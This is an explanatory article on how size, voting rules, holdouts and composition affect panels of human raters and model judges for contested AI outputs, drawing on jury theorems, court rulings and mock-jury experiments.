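# Designing juries of human and model evaluators for contested AI outputs: what jury research shows

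## What an evaluator jury is and what it has to decide

An evaluator jury is a group of judges who each assess the same AI output. An evaluator then combines their separate judgements into one result. The judges can be people (human raters), language models prompted to grade the output (model judges), or a mix of both. The idea comes from courts of law, which have used small groups to make decisions for centuries. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how the size, voting rule and membership of those groups affect their decisions.

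Panels are useful for judging AI outputs that have no answer key, and most useful for contested outputs, whose quality depends on values about which reasonable people disagree. Many other outputs don't need a panel. If a chatbot multiplies two numbers, for example, one person can check the result against an answer key.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. The chatbot gives the case for letting a terminally ill adult choose when to die, then the worry that old or disabled people would feel pressure to make that choice. It adds that laws differ between countries and declines to take a side. The panel must decide whether this reply treats both sides fairly. One rater, who nursed a parent through a painful death, thinks the reply gives too much space to abuses that may never happen. Another, who has a disability, thinks it covers the strongest objection too briefly.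 Both have read the reply correctly but disagree about what a fair account would contain, so rereading it will not settle their disagreement.

### How laboratories grade such replies now

Two leading AI companies have published their tests of political even-handedness, and in both a language model does the grading.

Anthropic began reporting political-bias assessments in February 2025, starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its method uses pairs of prompts that approach one topic from opposite political sides. On assisted dying, one prompt might ask for an argument for legalisation and the other for an argument against it. A grader compares the two replies and scores whether the model served both requests equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether it refused. The company conceded, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), that there is no agreed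 definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was itself a Claude model, so Anthropic checked it against other models. For each model under test, Anthropic took 250 replies to the same 250 prompts and compared the grades that different models gave them. Its public notes to the test, *political-neutrality-eval*, describe two measures of agreement: how often two graders gave the same yes-or-no answer on an item, and how closely their overall results matched. Overall results can match even when two graders often disagree on individual items, because one grader's extra passes on some items can offset its extra failures on others. AINews' *Anthropic releases new evaluation showing Claude's political even-handedness* reports high agreement between the grader and both Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

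Claude and GPT-5 differed most as graders on replies from Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a manual check, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Some of the difference may be technical. Anthropic took Claude's grade from the probability it put on its next word, but could not see GPT-5's probabilities and had it write out its grade instead, so the two cut-offs did not match exactly. But the manual check also suggests that the two models interpreted "even-handed" differently, as the two human raters did when judging the reply on assisted dying.

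OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's own test, which scores replies on five kinds of political bias. According to AINews' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5*, these include amplifying the user's political tone, voicing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. A version of GPT-5 graded GPT-5's replies. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* treats this as a problem because the grader also learned from text full of opinions.

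Agreement between graders is decent evidence that different models can apply the instructions in the same way, but much weaker evidence that the instructions capture fairness. Models trained on similar text may also share a blind spot. The obvious alternative is to ask people, as Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, did with two coauthors. They found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models.

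Neither company's test is a jury in the full sense. One model grades everything and others check a sample.

### How a trial jury works

A trial jury is a group of ordinary citizens who decide the outcome of a court case. In the United States, a court summons a pool of people, the venire, from the eligible population. The judge excuses some for cause, for instance because they know the defendant. The lawyers on each side may also use peremptory challenges to remove a limited number of others without giving a reason. The people who remain hear the evidence and the judge's instructions on the law, then deliberate in private.

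The first ballot is the jurors' votes before or at the start of this discussion. The jurors then argue until enough of them agree to satisfy the decision rule, which is the share of votes a verdict needs. Sometimes one or two jurors, called holdouts, keep a minority view after everyone else has agreed. If the rule requires unanimity and the holdouts do not change their votes, the jury hangs, meaning the trial ends without a verdict. The prosecution may then retry the case before new jurors.

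It is hard to tell whether a hung jury is a failure, because the holdout may have blocked a correct verdict or prevented an unjust one. Higginbotham and colleagues (2020), in *Better by the Dozen*, doubt that any empirical study will ever show which happened.

Anyone who sets up a jury, in a courtroom or for a chatbot, makes four choices:

- **Size:** how many judges sit.
- **Decision rule:** a simple majority, two thirds, unanimity or something else.
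- **Treatment of holdouts:** whether the panel presses them to agree, outvotes them or records their dissent.
- **Composition:** which groups, viewpoints or model families sit on the panel, and in what proportions.

Jury size and the requirement of unanimity have both varied in American courts. In *Juries in flux*, Parisi and Singh report that over the last 125 years, twenty-eight states reduced the size of their juries and three others allowed verdicts without unanimity. In federal civil trials, the judge chooses a number from six to twelve. Higginbotham and colleagues collected records of 1,831 such trials in 15 districts from 2016 to 2018 and found that 61 per cent began with eight jurors and 12 per cent with twelve.

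### The rulings that set off the research

From about the fourteenth century, a common-law jury had twelve members. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one that this number was not essential and let Florida keep using six jurors for most crimes. The majority reasoned that a jury of any size was acceptable if it served the purposes of a jury as well as twelve people would. In *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, jury scholars Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026) find five such purposes in the opinion: representing a cross-section of the community, deliberating effectively, keeping the majority from overwhelming the minority, finding facts reliably and reaching sound verdicts.

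That turned a constitutional question into an empirical one, which almost nobody had studied. The Court wrote that experiments had shown "no discernible difference" between the results of six and twelve jurors, and it cited six items in support. Calabresi and colleagues went through them. None systematically compared the verdicts of six jurors with those of twelve. One was a judge's impression of five-person juries in trials over the price of land taken by the state. Another rested on conversations with a court clerk and three lawyers about 43 civil cases in Massachusetts, and a third summarised that article. Of the other three, one repeated a law dean's opinion, one announced a future test of six-person juries in New Jersey, and one discussed saving money.

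Their brief is advocacy, and several of its signatories wrote the studies it relies on. Higginbotham and colleagues, who also favour twelve, give the same account of the footnote and credit the jury researcher Hans Zeisel with exposing it soon afterwards. They describe many experiments in the following years, nearly all of which found that larger and smaller juries work differently.

In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), the Court applied similar reasoning to the decision rule and allowed states to convict without a unanimous jury. By *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), which concerned a jury of five, it had real studies to read. Justice Harry Blackmun reviewed them and concluded that five was too few. Most of the studies had compared juries of six with juries of twelve, so they counted against *Williams* at least as much as against Georgia's jury of five, yet Blackmun's opinion reaffirmed *Williams*. Calabresi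 and colleagues found a partial explanation in Blackmun's papers. A law clerk had told him that *Williams* was wrong, and Blackmun answered that it was "on the books" and worried that the next case would be about four jurors, and then three. Justice Lewis Powell wrote only that "a line has to be drawn somewhere", and criticised the use of statistics altogether.

In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court required unanimous verdicts for serious crimes because the Sixth Amendment guarantees a jury trial, and a jury trial meant one with a unanimous verdict when the amendment came into force in 1791. The Court dismissed the functional analysis in *Apodaca* as incomplete.

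*Williams* is still the law, but the Court may soon overrule it. On 15 June 2026 it agreed to hear the appeal of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom six jurors convicted of practising with a suspended licence. Argument is set for 13 January 2027 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida*, 2026). Florida uses six jurors for every crime that does not carry the death penalty. Kian's *Brief for Petitioner* (Eisinger, Petillo and colleagues, 2026) lists six other states that allow fewer than twelve for at least some felonies: Connecticut, Indiana, Louisiana and Massachusetts permit six, and Arizona and Utah permit eight. Florida replies that overruling *Williams* would put thousands of convictions at risk (Sherman, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*, 2026).

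The lawyers' main argument is historical. They also attack the social science in *Williams*, but the Court could rule for Kian based on what "jury" meant in 1791, without considering any studies. Someone designing an evaluator jury has no founding text to consult, so they have to work out what the panel is for and whether their design does that job. The Court asked the same questions in *Williams* but answered them badly.

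### Four things a panel may be for

The five purposes in *Williams* mix ends with means, since good deliberation and protection for the minority matter mostly because of what they lead to. Separating four ends is more useful for an evaluator: finding a fact, giving repeatable results, representing a population, and being accepted as legitimate. A design that serves one of these ends can do badly on another.

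The plainest task is finding a fact. Kian either treated patients while his licence was suspended or he did not, and six jurors who all agree can still be wrong about it. The reply on assisted dying also makes factual claims. Anyone can look up whether it misstates a country's law, and the evaluator should probably check such points separately before asking about fairness. But no record shows whether the reply was fair. To score the judges' accuracy, a researcher must pick a reference label, the answer that will count as correct, and for a contested output that label is usually some group's opinion.

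Courts also decide questions that are not purely factual. *Ballew* was an obscenity case, and American law defines obscenity partly by community standards. Juries also set damages for injuries. Calabresi and colleagues take up a benchmark for these awards from earlier jury research, which is the average sum the whole community would have awarded if every member had heard the case. An evaluator could similarly ask what a whole population would say about the chatbot's reply. Someone still has to choose the population, and the chatbot's users, the adults of one country and people with a terminal illness might give quite different answers.

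Repeatability means that a second panel, set up the same way, would return the same result. Courts rarely learn whether their juries' verdicts are repeatable, because they seldom try a case twice. An evaluator can test repeatability by giving the same reply to twenty panels. The agreement checks at Anthropic test something close to this, but a panel can pass them without being right or representing anybody. For example, ten copies of one model may return the same grade every time, whatever that model's bias.

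A representative panel may not produce agreement or stable results. If a country divides over what counts as a fair account of assisted dying, a panel that mirrors the country should divide too, and unanimity should raise suspicion about how the evaluator chose the members or what happened in their discussion. A small panel drawn at random may also split differently from the next one, so random selection can be fair to the population and still give unstable results.

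Legitimacy depends on whether the people who live with a decision accept it. Calabresi and colleagues warn that inconsistent jury rules could reduce public confidence, and Higginbotham and colleagues say the same of eccentric verdicts, though neither group measures this effect. An opponent of assisted dying could reasonably dismiss three language models' finding that a chatbot's answer is fair, however closely the models agree, and would have more reason to do so if the company that built the chatbot also built the judges.

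Evaluators also differ from courts because they don't have to resolve disagreement. A court cannot convict a defendant by 70 per cent, so it needs a decision rule and a way to deal with holdouts. An evaluator can report that seven of twelve judges found the reply fair and that most of the other five oppose legalisation, which gives a developer far more information than the word "fair" would. Current practice discards some of this information. Anthropic converts each grader's probability to a yes or no at 0.5, so a pair of replies that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 0.99.

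Sometimes the evaluator does need one answer. A company may have to choose which of two versions of a chatbot to release, or a training process may need a single score for each reply. Like a court, the evaluator then has to decide in advance how many votes are enough and what happens if the panel can't reach that number.

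## What probability models predict about panel size and voting rules

The oldest argument for adding judges is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each judge picks the correct answer with the same probability, p, and that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a majority of three or more judges is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows.

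For an odd number of judges, n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), adding up every i from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here i is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i judges out of n. If nine judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are 17.2, 26.7, 26.7, 15.6 and 4.0 per cent. Added together, these give the majority about a 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance would be about 78 per cent with three such judges and 98 per cent with twenty-five.

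When each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right 27 per cent of the time and a majority of twenty-five only 15 per cent. When each judge is right exactly half the time, adding judges doesn't change the majority's accuracy. An evaluator who adds judges therefore needs some reason to think that they are right more than half the time on this kind of question.

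*More, better or different?* (2024) restates the theorem in terms of the panel's average accuracy, so the judges need not be equally good. It also describes a result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding on which mix of judges does best for a given average. For three judges who average 70 per cent, the best mix is two who are always right and one who is right 10 per cent of the time. That panel never errs, but only because its two perfect members always form a majority, so the result is not a reason to add a bad judge.

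A split vote alone does not show that a panel has failed, because even an ideal panel will often be divided. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often this happens when AI advisers meet all of Condorcet's conditions. With twenty advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers end up on each side about 61 per cent of the time. For nine judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the same formula gives 80 per cent.

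If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority's chance of being right depends only on its margin and the judges' accuracy, because opposite votes from equally accurate judges cancel out. When each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, a five-to-four majority has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the same as a single judge. A seven-to-two majority has an almost 99 per cent chance.

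These results all assume that the question has a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the main metaphysical assumption behind theorems of this kind. Condorcet's reasoning applies when nine judges check whether the chatbot's reply on assisted dying misstates a country's law. When they judge whether the reply is fair, p, the probability that a judge is correct, has no meaning until someone supplies a reference label. The theorem then describes how often the majority will agree with whoever wrote the label.

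### When judges make the same mistakes

Independence is the least plausible of Condorcet's assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it notoriously violated and blame it for the theorem's implausible conclusion that a large enough crowd cannot be wrong. Judges all read the same reply, and a passage that misleads one of them will probably mislead others. An analyst can try to restore independence by looking at one reply at a time, which holds the shared cause fixed. But then the other assumption, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, can fail when the reply is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann see a fundamental tension between the two assumptions and defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones but still fallible.

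The effective number of votes measures how much a panel loses to shared mistakes. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct vote, and let v be the variance of one judge's score. If k judges are independent, the variance of their average score is v/k, so the average becomes steadier as the panel grows. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of r, each pair also adds a covariance of rv. The sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so the variance of the average becomes

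[kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of m independent judges would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 12/3.2, or 3.75, independent votes. Doubling the panel to twenty-four raises this only to 4.3, and a hundred judges would be equivalent to 4.8. The ceiling is 1/r, or five votes at this correlation, however many judges the evaluator adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same pattern for correlated information sources in general.

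The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who resemble one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models and found an average correlation of 0.39 on one task. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes.

Kohli notes that the formula assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs. The formula measures how steady the average is, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how often the majority will be right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that panels with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy.

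Two imaginary panels of nine show how large the difference can be. In both, each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.2, so the formula counts each panel as 3.5 independent votes. In the first panel, all the judges copy one member on a fifth of the replies and vote independently on the rest, and their majority is right 86 per cent of the time.

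The judges in the second panel never copy each other, but some replies are misleading. On two thirds of the replies each judge is right 84.5 per cent of the time, and on the misleading third only 41 per cent. Their majority is right 76 per cent of the time. With hundreds of judges, the first panel's accuracy would rise to 94 per cent and the second's would fall to 67 per cent, which is worse than a single judge's.

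Measuring r requires reference labels, because r is the correlation between judges' errors. The correlation between their raw votes can't replace it, because two judges would agree on every reply whether they were both perfect or had identical prejudices.

Courts provide a rough test of what happens when jurors influence each other. *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox* (Luppi and Parisi, 2013) calculates that smaller juries should have cut the share of trials ending in a hung jury from 5.5 per cent to 2.1 per cent. Instead, the share in state criminal courts rose from 5.5 per cent in 1955–58 to 6.2 per cent in 1980–98. The paper suggests that jurors, who have to speak in turn, partly follow whoever spoke first, so a large jury can reach unanimity about as easily as a small one. The comparison over time is weak, since the two periods differ in much besides jury size and only eleven states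 allowed fewer than twelve jurors for felonies. But the paper also lists several studies that compared juries of six and twelve directly and found no significant difference in hung-jury rates.

### The panel as a sample of a population

If a panel is meant to represent a population, an evaluator can assess it without knowing the correct answer. The judges are a sample, and the evaluator wants to know how closely such a small sample will resemble the population. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Ballew* when it rejected a jury of five.

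Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and the evaluator picks judges at random. The chance that a panel of k judges includes nobody from the group is 0.9^k, and the chance that it includes exactly one is k × 0.1 × 0.9^(k − 1). Subtracting the first from 1 gives the chance of at least one member, and subtracting both gives the chance of at least two. The first two rows below show these results. The other rows assume a population split 60 to 40 on whether a reply is fair.

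| Outcome | Panel of 6 | Panel of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one member of the 10% group | 47% | 72% |
| At least two members of the 10% group | 11% | 34% |
| Panel majority matches the population's | 54% | 67% |
| Panel ties | 28% | 18% |
| Panel majority reverses the population's | 18% | 16% |

A panel would need 29 judges to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member of the group. Actual juries also differ from these figures because lawyers remove some of the people a court calls. An evaluator who wants the group's view can avoid the problem by reserving seats for its members.

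Doubling the panel from six judges to twelve barely reduces the chance of a reversal and mostly turns ties into majorities that match the population. If a coin toss settles ties, the smaller side of the population wins 32 per cent of the time with six judges and 25 per cent with twelve. Getting that figure below 5 per cent takes about 65 judges. Two panels of twelve from the same population would return the same result (fair, unfair or tied) only about half the time.

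This is Condorcet's arithmetic with p at 0.6, except that "correct" now means "what most of the population thinks". Random selection also satisfies the independence assumption. It doesn't matter if people in the population got their opinions from each other, because those opinions are what the evaluator is trying to measure. But language models are not a random sample of any human population, so none of these percentages apply to a panel of them.

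### Voting under unanimity

The calculations so far assume that judges vote for what they believe. Under that assumption, requiring unanimity makes it very unlikely that an innocent defendant will be convicted. If each of twelve jurors has an independent 30 per cent chance of mistaking an innocent defendant for a guilty one, all twelve will do so in about one in two million trials. But nearly all guilty defendants also go free, since twelve jurors who are each right 70 per cent of the time will all recognise guilt in only 1.4 per cent of cases.

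Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that rational jurors would not always vote honestly. A juror who thinks the evidence points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty. If those eleven are voting honestly, then eleven readings of the evidence point to guilt and one to innocence, and at 70 per cent accuracy the odds of guilt are about 4,800 to one. So she should vote guilty. But if every juror reasoned like this, a guilty vote would carry no information. In the model's equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy alone, jurors who lean towards innocence vote guilty some of the time.

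Requiring a unanimous vote to convict can lead to many wrong verdicts. Suppose that the twelve jurors start with even odds of guilt and think the two kinds of error equally serious. In the model's equilibrium, a juror who leans towards innocence still votes guilty 82 per cent of the time, and the jury convicts 21 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 48 per cent of guilty ones. If seven votes are enough to convict, honest voting is an equilibrium and the two error rates fall to 4 and 12 per cent.

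Under unanimity, a bigger jury can convict a larger share of innocent defendants, since six of these jurors would convict only 19 per cent. The figures depend heavily on the standard of proof. If the twelve jurors want to be 90 per cent sure before convicting, they convict about half a per cent of innocent defendants but acquit 86 per cent of guilty ones.

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the model leaves out two features of real trials: mistrials and communication between jurors. Feddersen and Pesendorfer treat anything short of twelve guilty votes as an acquittal, but an acquittal usually needs unanimity too. A juror's vote therefore also matters when the other eleven favour acquittal, and in that case a guilty vote would be a mistake. The two situations give the juror opposite incentives, so honest voting can make sense again. Jurors who take a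 straw poll first can also vote knowing how everyone else reads the evidence. Coughlan showed that with either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

The straw poll helps only if jurors answer it truthfully, and a juror who would convict on thinner evidence than the others has a motive to exaggerate. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) note in *Consistency and Communication in Committees* that Coughlan found truthful sharing impossible in the standard model when members differ in this way. They show that it can be possible under a different assumption about how members' pieces of information are related. The straw poll may therefore fail when the judges of a contested output disagree about values.

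Laboratory evidence supports half of the original argument. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave participants private clues about a defendant's guilt and had them vote in juries of three or six, by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, many voted to convict against their own clue, roughly as the theory predicted. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. A model in which people vote strategically but make errors can explain both findings, the second because one mistaken vote for acquittal blocks a conviction under unanimity.

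Unlike real jurors, participants in such experiments usually know exactly how reliable their clues are. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld this information and still found strategic voting. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, found that majority rule with a veto worked better than unanimity. Under that rule, members can record mild opposition without blocking the decision. But some participants seemed to vote strategically and others honestly, and how the researchers described the veto affected the result.

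In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet propose a different reason why a deciding vote may be insincere. They examined 1,960 Louisiana juries from 2011 to 2016, when ten of twelve votes were enough for a verdict. Fewer than 1 per cent ended with nine votes to convict, one short of the threshold, while 17 per cent ended with exactly ten. They interpret this as jurors casting the deciding vote to avoid a hung jury. The court records alone can't establish this, because ordinary persuasion would produce much the same jump if juries with nine votes kept talking and stopped once they reached ten.

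Their experiments are better evidence. Participants voted on whether to punish another person for selfish behaviour, and those whose vote could tip the group into punishment chose it more often than those whose vote could not. In a larger experiment with 1,633 people, voters who could tip the group into punishment also came to believe that the target deserved more of it. The effect did not appear when the deciding vote would acquit.

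Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument applies only to questions with a correct answer, because their juror treats eleven contrary votes as evidence that she has misjudged the facts. If she disagrees with the others about what is fair, their votes mostly reflect their values and give her much less reason to doubt herself. The urge to finish that Davenport and Winet describe could affect a panel on any question, including one with no correct answer. Whoever runs the panel can largely avoid both problems by collecting each judge's vote separately and not telling the judges how many votes decide the result.

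### How the members' information matters

Discussion also brings out information that some jurors have and others lack. Grim, Singer and colleagues simulated this on a computer in *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*. Each run starts with 100 reasons for guilt or innocence, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The defendant counts as guilty if the reasons for guilt have the greater total strength. Twelve simulated jurors start with 15 reasons each and lean toward the verdict their own reasons support more strongly. At each step, a random juror shares a random reason and the others add it to their own. The run ends when all twelve lean the same way. The researchers ran each set-up 10,000 times and counted the correct verdicts.

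The jury model represents diversity by dividing jurors into two subgroups with access to different reasons. In the basic version, half of the incriminating reasons are available at first only to subgroup A, and half of the exculpatory reasons only to subgroup B. Juries with six members from each subgroup did best. When the evidence for innocence was very strong, three B jurors were enough for a high success rate, but closer cases needed more. Even when the subgroups differed only in having different random sets of reasons, mixed juries did slightly better because their members brought fewer duplicate reasons.

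Surprisingly, restricting communication between subgroups made evenly split juries more accurate. In Grim and colleagues' model, all jurors had access to the same pool of reasons but heard a reason from the other subgroup only one time in ten. These juries reached the correct verdict 83.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.6 per cent when everyone heard everything. Agreement took longer, so jurors shared more reasons before the verdict, and the average juror ended up holding 45.1 reasons rather than 36.4. Cutting off communication entirely would make agreement rare.

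Unanimity also beat simple majority and an 80 per cent threshold in every condition where the researchers compared them, although some earlier mathematical work had favoured simple majorities. A jury that needs all twelve votes has to talk longer, which nearly always helps in this model. The simulated jurors have unlimited memories, never challenge an argument, and all give any particular reason the same weight, so their juries almost never hang.

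People judging the assisted-dying reply could hear every reason and still disagree about how much the pressure on disabled people should count. For them, no total strength defines the right verdict, so the success rates don't apply. The model still gives some grounds to expect that a mixed panel will raise more considerations than a uniform one, whether or not its members agree.

### When votes on the criteria contradict the verdict

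Evaluators often break a judgement into criteria. Suppose a reply on assisted dying counts as fair only if it presents the case for legalisation properly and also presents the case against it properly. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Case for is adequate | Case against is adequate | Reply is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
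| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts contradict each other, although each judge is consistent. Two of the three judges think the case for is adequate and two think the case against is adequate, so the reply is fair by the panel's own definition, yet two of the three think it is unfair. If every combination of answers on the two criteria were equally likely, a panel of three would contradict itself about 9 per cent of the time. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no voting procedure that treats all judges alike and all questions alike can always avoid such conflicts.

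In *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, Kopecky and Betz simulated groups that vote on one statement at a time. Groups with many different opinions ran a significant risk of contradicting themselves, but polarisation did not have that effect. This makes sense because if a panel splits into two camps that each vote as a block, the larger camp wins every vote, and its views are consistent. In a more varied panel, different people can form the majority on each statement, so the results can contradict each other.

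Where each criterion has a correct answer, accuracy depends on whether the panel votes on the overall question or on each criterion separately. If nine independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time on each of two criteria, and a reply meets both, each judge has only a 49 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of recognising that it does. This is just below Condorcet's threshold of 50 per cent, so a majority vote on the overall question passes the reply only 48 per cent of the time, while separate majority votes on the two criteria pass it 81 per cent of the time. The overall vote is better when a reply fails one criterion, rejecting it 98 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for separate votes.

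The contradiction can arise even when there is no correct answer, so it can affect a panel judging a contested output as easily as one checking facts. Kopecky and Betz raise two possible responses on the page for their study, *Belief aggregation on argument maps in diverse and polarised groups*. A group can issue several separate recommendations, each consistent but none with majority support, or it can limit itself to the issues on which its majority view is consistent. An evaluator who needs one score has to decide before the vote whether to base it on the panel's votes on the criteria or on the overall question, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick the result.

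## Mock-jury experiments on size, voting rules and moral ratings

Probability models rely on assumptions about how jurors vote and influence one another, while mock-jury experiments let researchers observe both. In a typical study, volunteers read or watch the same trial and privately record a verdict before deliberating in groups. The researcher randomly assigns the groups to conditions that differ in one respect, such as group size or the number of votes needed for a verdict. Because every group judges the same evidence, a consistent difference in verdicts between conditions must come from the factor that was varied.

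Comparisons of real trials can't isolate a cause the way mock-jury experiments can. Joan Kessler's *An Empirical Study of Six and Twelve-Member Jury Decision-Making Processes* (1973) mentions a comparison of real juries in a place where litigants could ask for six or twelve jurors. They asked for twelve in the harder cases, so any difference in the verdicts might have come from the cases rather than the number of jurors.

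Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, found 206 studies of deliberating juries published from 1955 to 1999, of which 136 used mock juries. Most of the other 70 relied on court records. With a mock jury, the researcher controls the evidence and can listen to the deliberations, but the trial is less realistic. Many of the volunteers who served as mock jurors were students. Most studies before 1985 gave them a written account of the trial, and the typical study allowed 30 minutes for deliberation.

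Researchers disagree about how well mock juries represent real ones. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) suggests checking whether the volunteers resemble real jurors, whether the trial was realistic, whether the groups deliberated, and how seriously they took the task. Devine and colleagues think the available evidence shows that mock juries behave much like real ones. But Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* describes work at University College London, which draws on research that casts serious doubt on using mock juries to learn about real jurors' attitudes.

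Like mock jurors, members of an evaluator jury usually work from a short text, and their decisions don't send anyone to prison. Some of the features that make mock juries a poor guide to courts therefore make them a better guide to evaluation. The difference in task is a bigger obstacle to applying the findings, because most mock jurors decide whether someone committed a crime and are instructed to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt.

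### Six jurors or twelve

Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, pooled 17 studies that compared juries of six with juries of twelve. The studies covered 2,061 juries, some of them real, and about 15,000 jurors. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups. They also deliberated longer, hung more often and possibly remembered the testimony more accurately.

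Devine and colleagues give more results from the same analysis, although they reverse its finding on hung juries. Larger juries took 20 minutes longer on average, and 44 minutes longer in the three studies of real juries. Members of smaller juries took part more, and more equally. Juries of twelve were no more likely to reach the "correct" verdict, meaning the one most of the population preferred.

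The pooled result on hung juries doesn't necessarily conflict with the individual studies Luppi and Parisi listed, which found no significant difference. An effect too small to reach significance in any one study can still reach it in a pooled analysis of seventeen.

Roper (1980), in *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, studied why larger juries hang more often. He formed 110 juries from 928 people on the jury rolls of a Kentucky county. They sat in a courtroom and watched a 90-minute video of a murder trial in which the real jury had hung. Roper counted how many jurors were in the minority on each jury's first ballot. He called a minority of two or more "viable", because earlier conformity experiments had found that a person with even one ally resists a majority much better than a person alone.

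Viable minorities appeared in 80 per cent of juries of ten to twelve and 33 per cent of juries of six. Juries with a lone dissenter reached the majority's verdict 88 per cent of the time and otherwise hung. Juries with a viable minority reached the majority's verdict 57 per cent of the time, hung 27 per cent of the time and switched to the minority's verdict 16 per cent of the time.

This explains why a ten-to-two split differs from a five-to-one split, although the proportions are the same. It also shows why conviction rates are a poor test of whether jury size matters. Among juries that reached a verdict, the conviction rate was 41 per cent for both six-person and twelve-person juries.

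Some of Roper's comparisons rest on very few juries. Among juries that began with a clear majority, 8 of 33 larger juries and 1 of 21 juries of six hung, and this gap could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when he included the juries that began without a clear majority. Viable minorities in juries of six won over the majority in 3 of the 5 cases that ended in a verdict, compared with 1 of 19 in the larger juries. Roper's explanation is that two people in a jury of six have only four others to convince.

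The way a group organises its discussion can also give dissenters allies. In an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori (1995), which Devine and colleagues describe, juries of six began with a four-to-two split in a case that carried the death penalty. Half of the juries first talked in groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group, where they outnumbered the third member. These juries never chose death and generally failed to agree, while the juries that stayed together usually chose death.

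Some early experiments found no difference between six-person and twelve-person juries. The Supreme Court relied on one of them, by Kessler, when it approved six-person juries for federal civil trials in *Colgrove v. Battin* (1973). Kessler showed students a video of a personal injury trial and compared eight juries of each size. Diamond obtained the unpublished first ballots and reported in *A Jury Experiment Reanalyzed* (1974) that nearly 80 per cent of the jurors had favoured the defendant before discussion. Ten of the sixteen juries already had the five-sixths majority they needed for a verdict. Of the other six, three hung and three found for the defendant.

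Diamond compared this to testing two kitchen knives on frozen beef, where both fail and the tester can't learn which is sharper. The sample was also far too small. If all eight six-person juries had found for the defendant, at least five of the eight twelve-person juries would have had to find for the plaintiff for the difference to be statistically significant.

Kessler had also reported that minority jurors spoke more in juries of six than in juries of twelve, each making on average 21 per cent of the comments in the smaller juries and 13 per cent in the larger. But an equal share would be 16.7 per cent in a jury of six and 8.3 per cent in a jury of twelve, so relative to an equal share, minority jurors spoke more in the larger juries.

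An evaluator could easily repeat Kessler's mistake. A company that tests panels of three and nine on replies that nearly everyone finds acceptable will see no difference between them, and may conclude that three judges are enough. To find out whether panel size matters, the company has to include replies that judges disagree about.

### What happens when a jury can stop early

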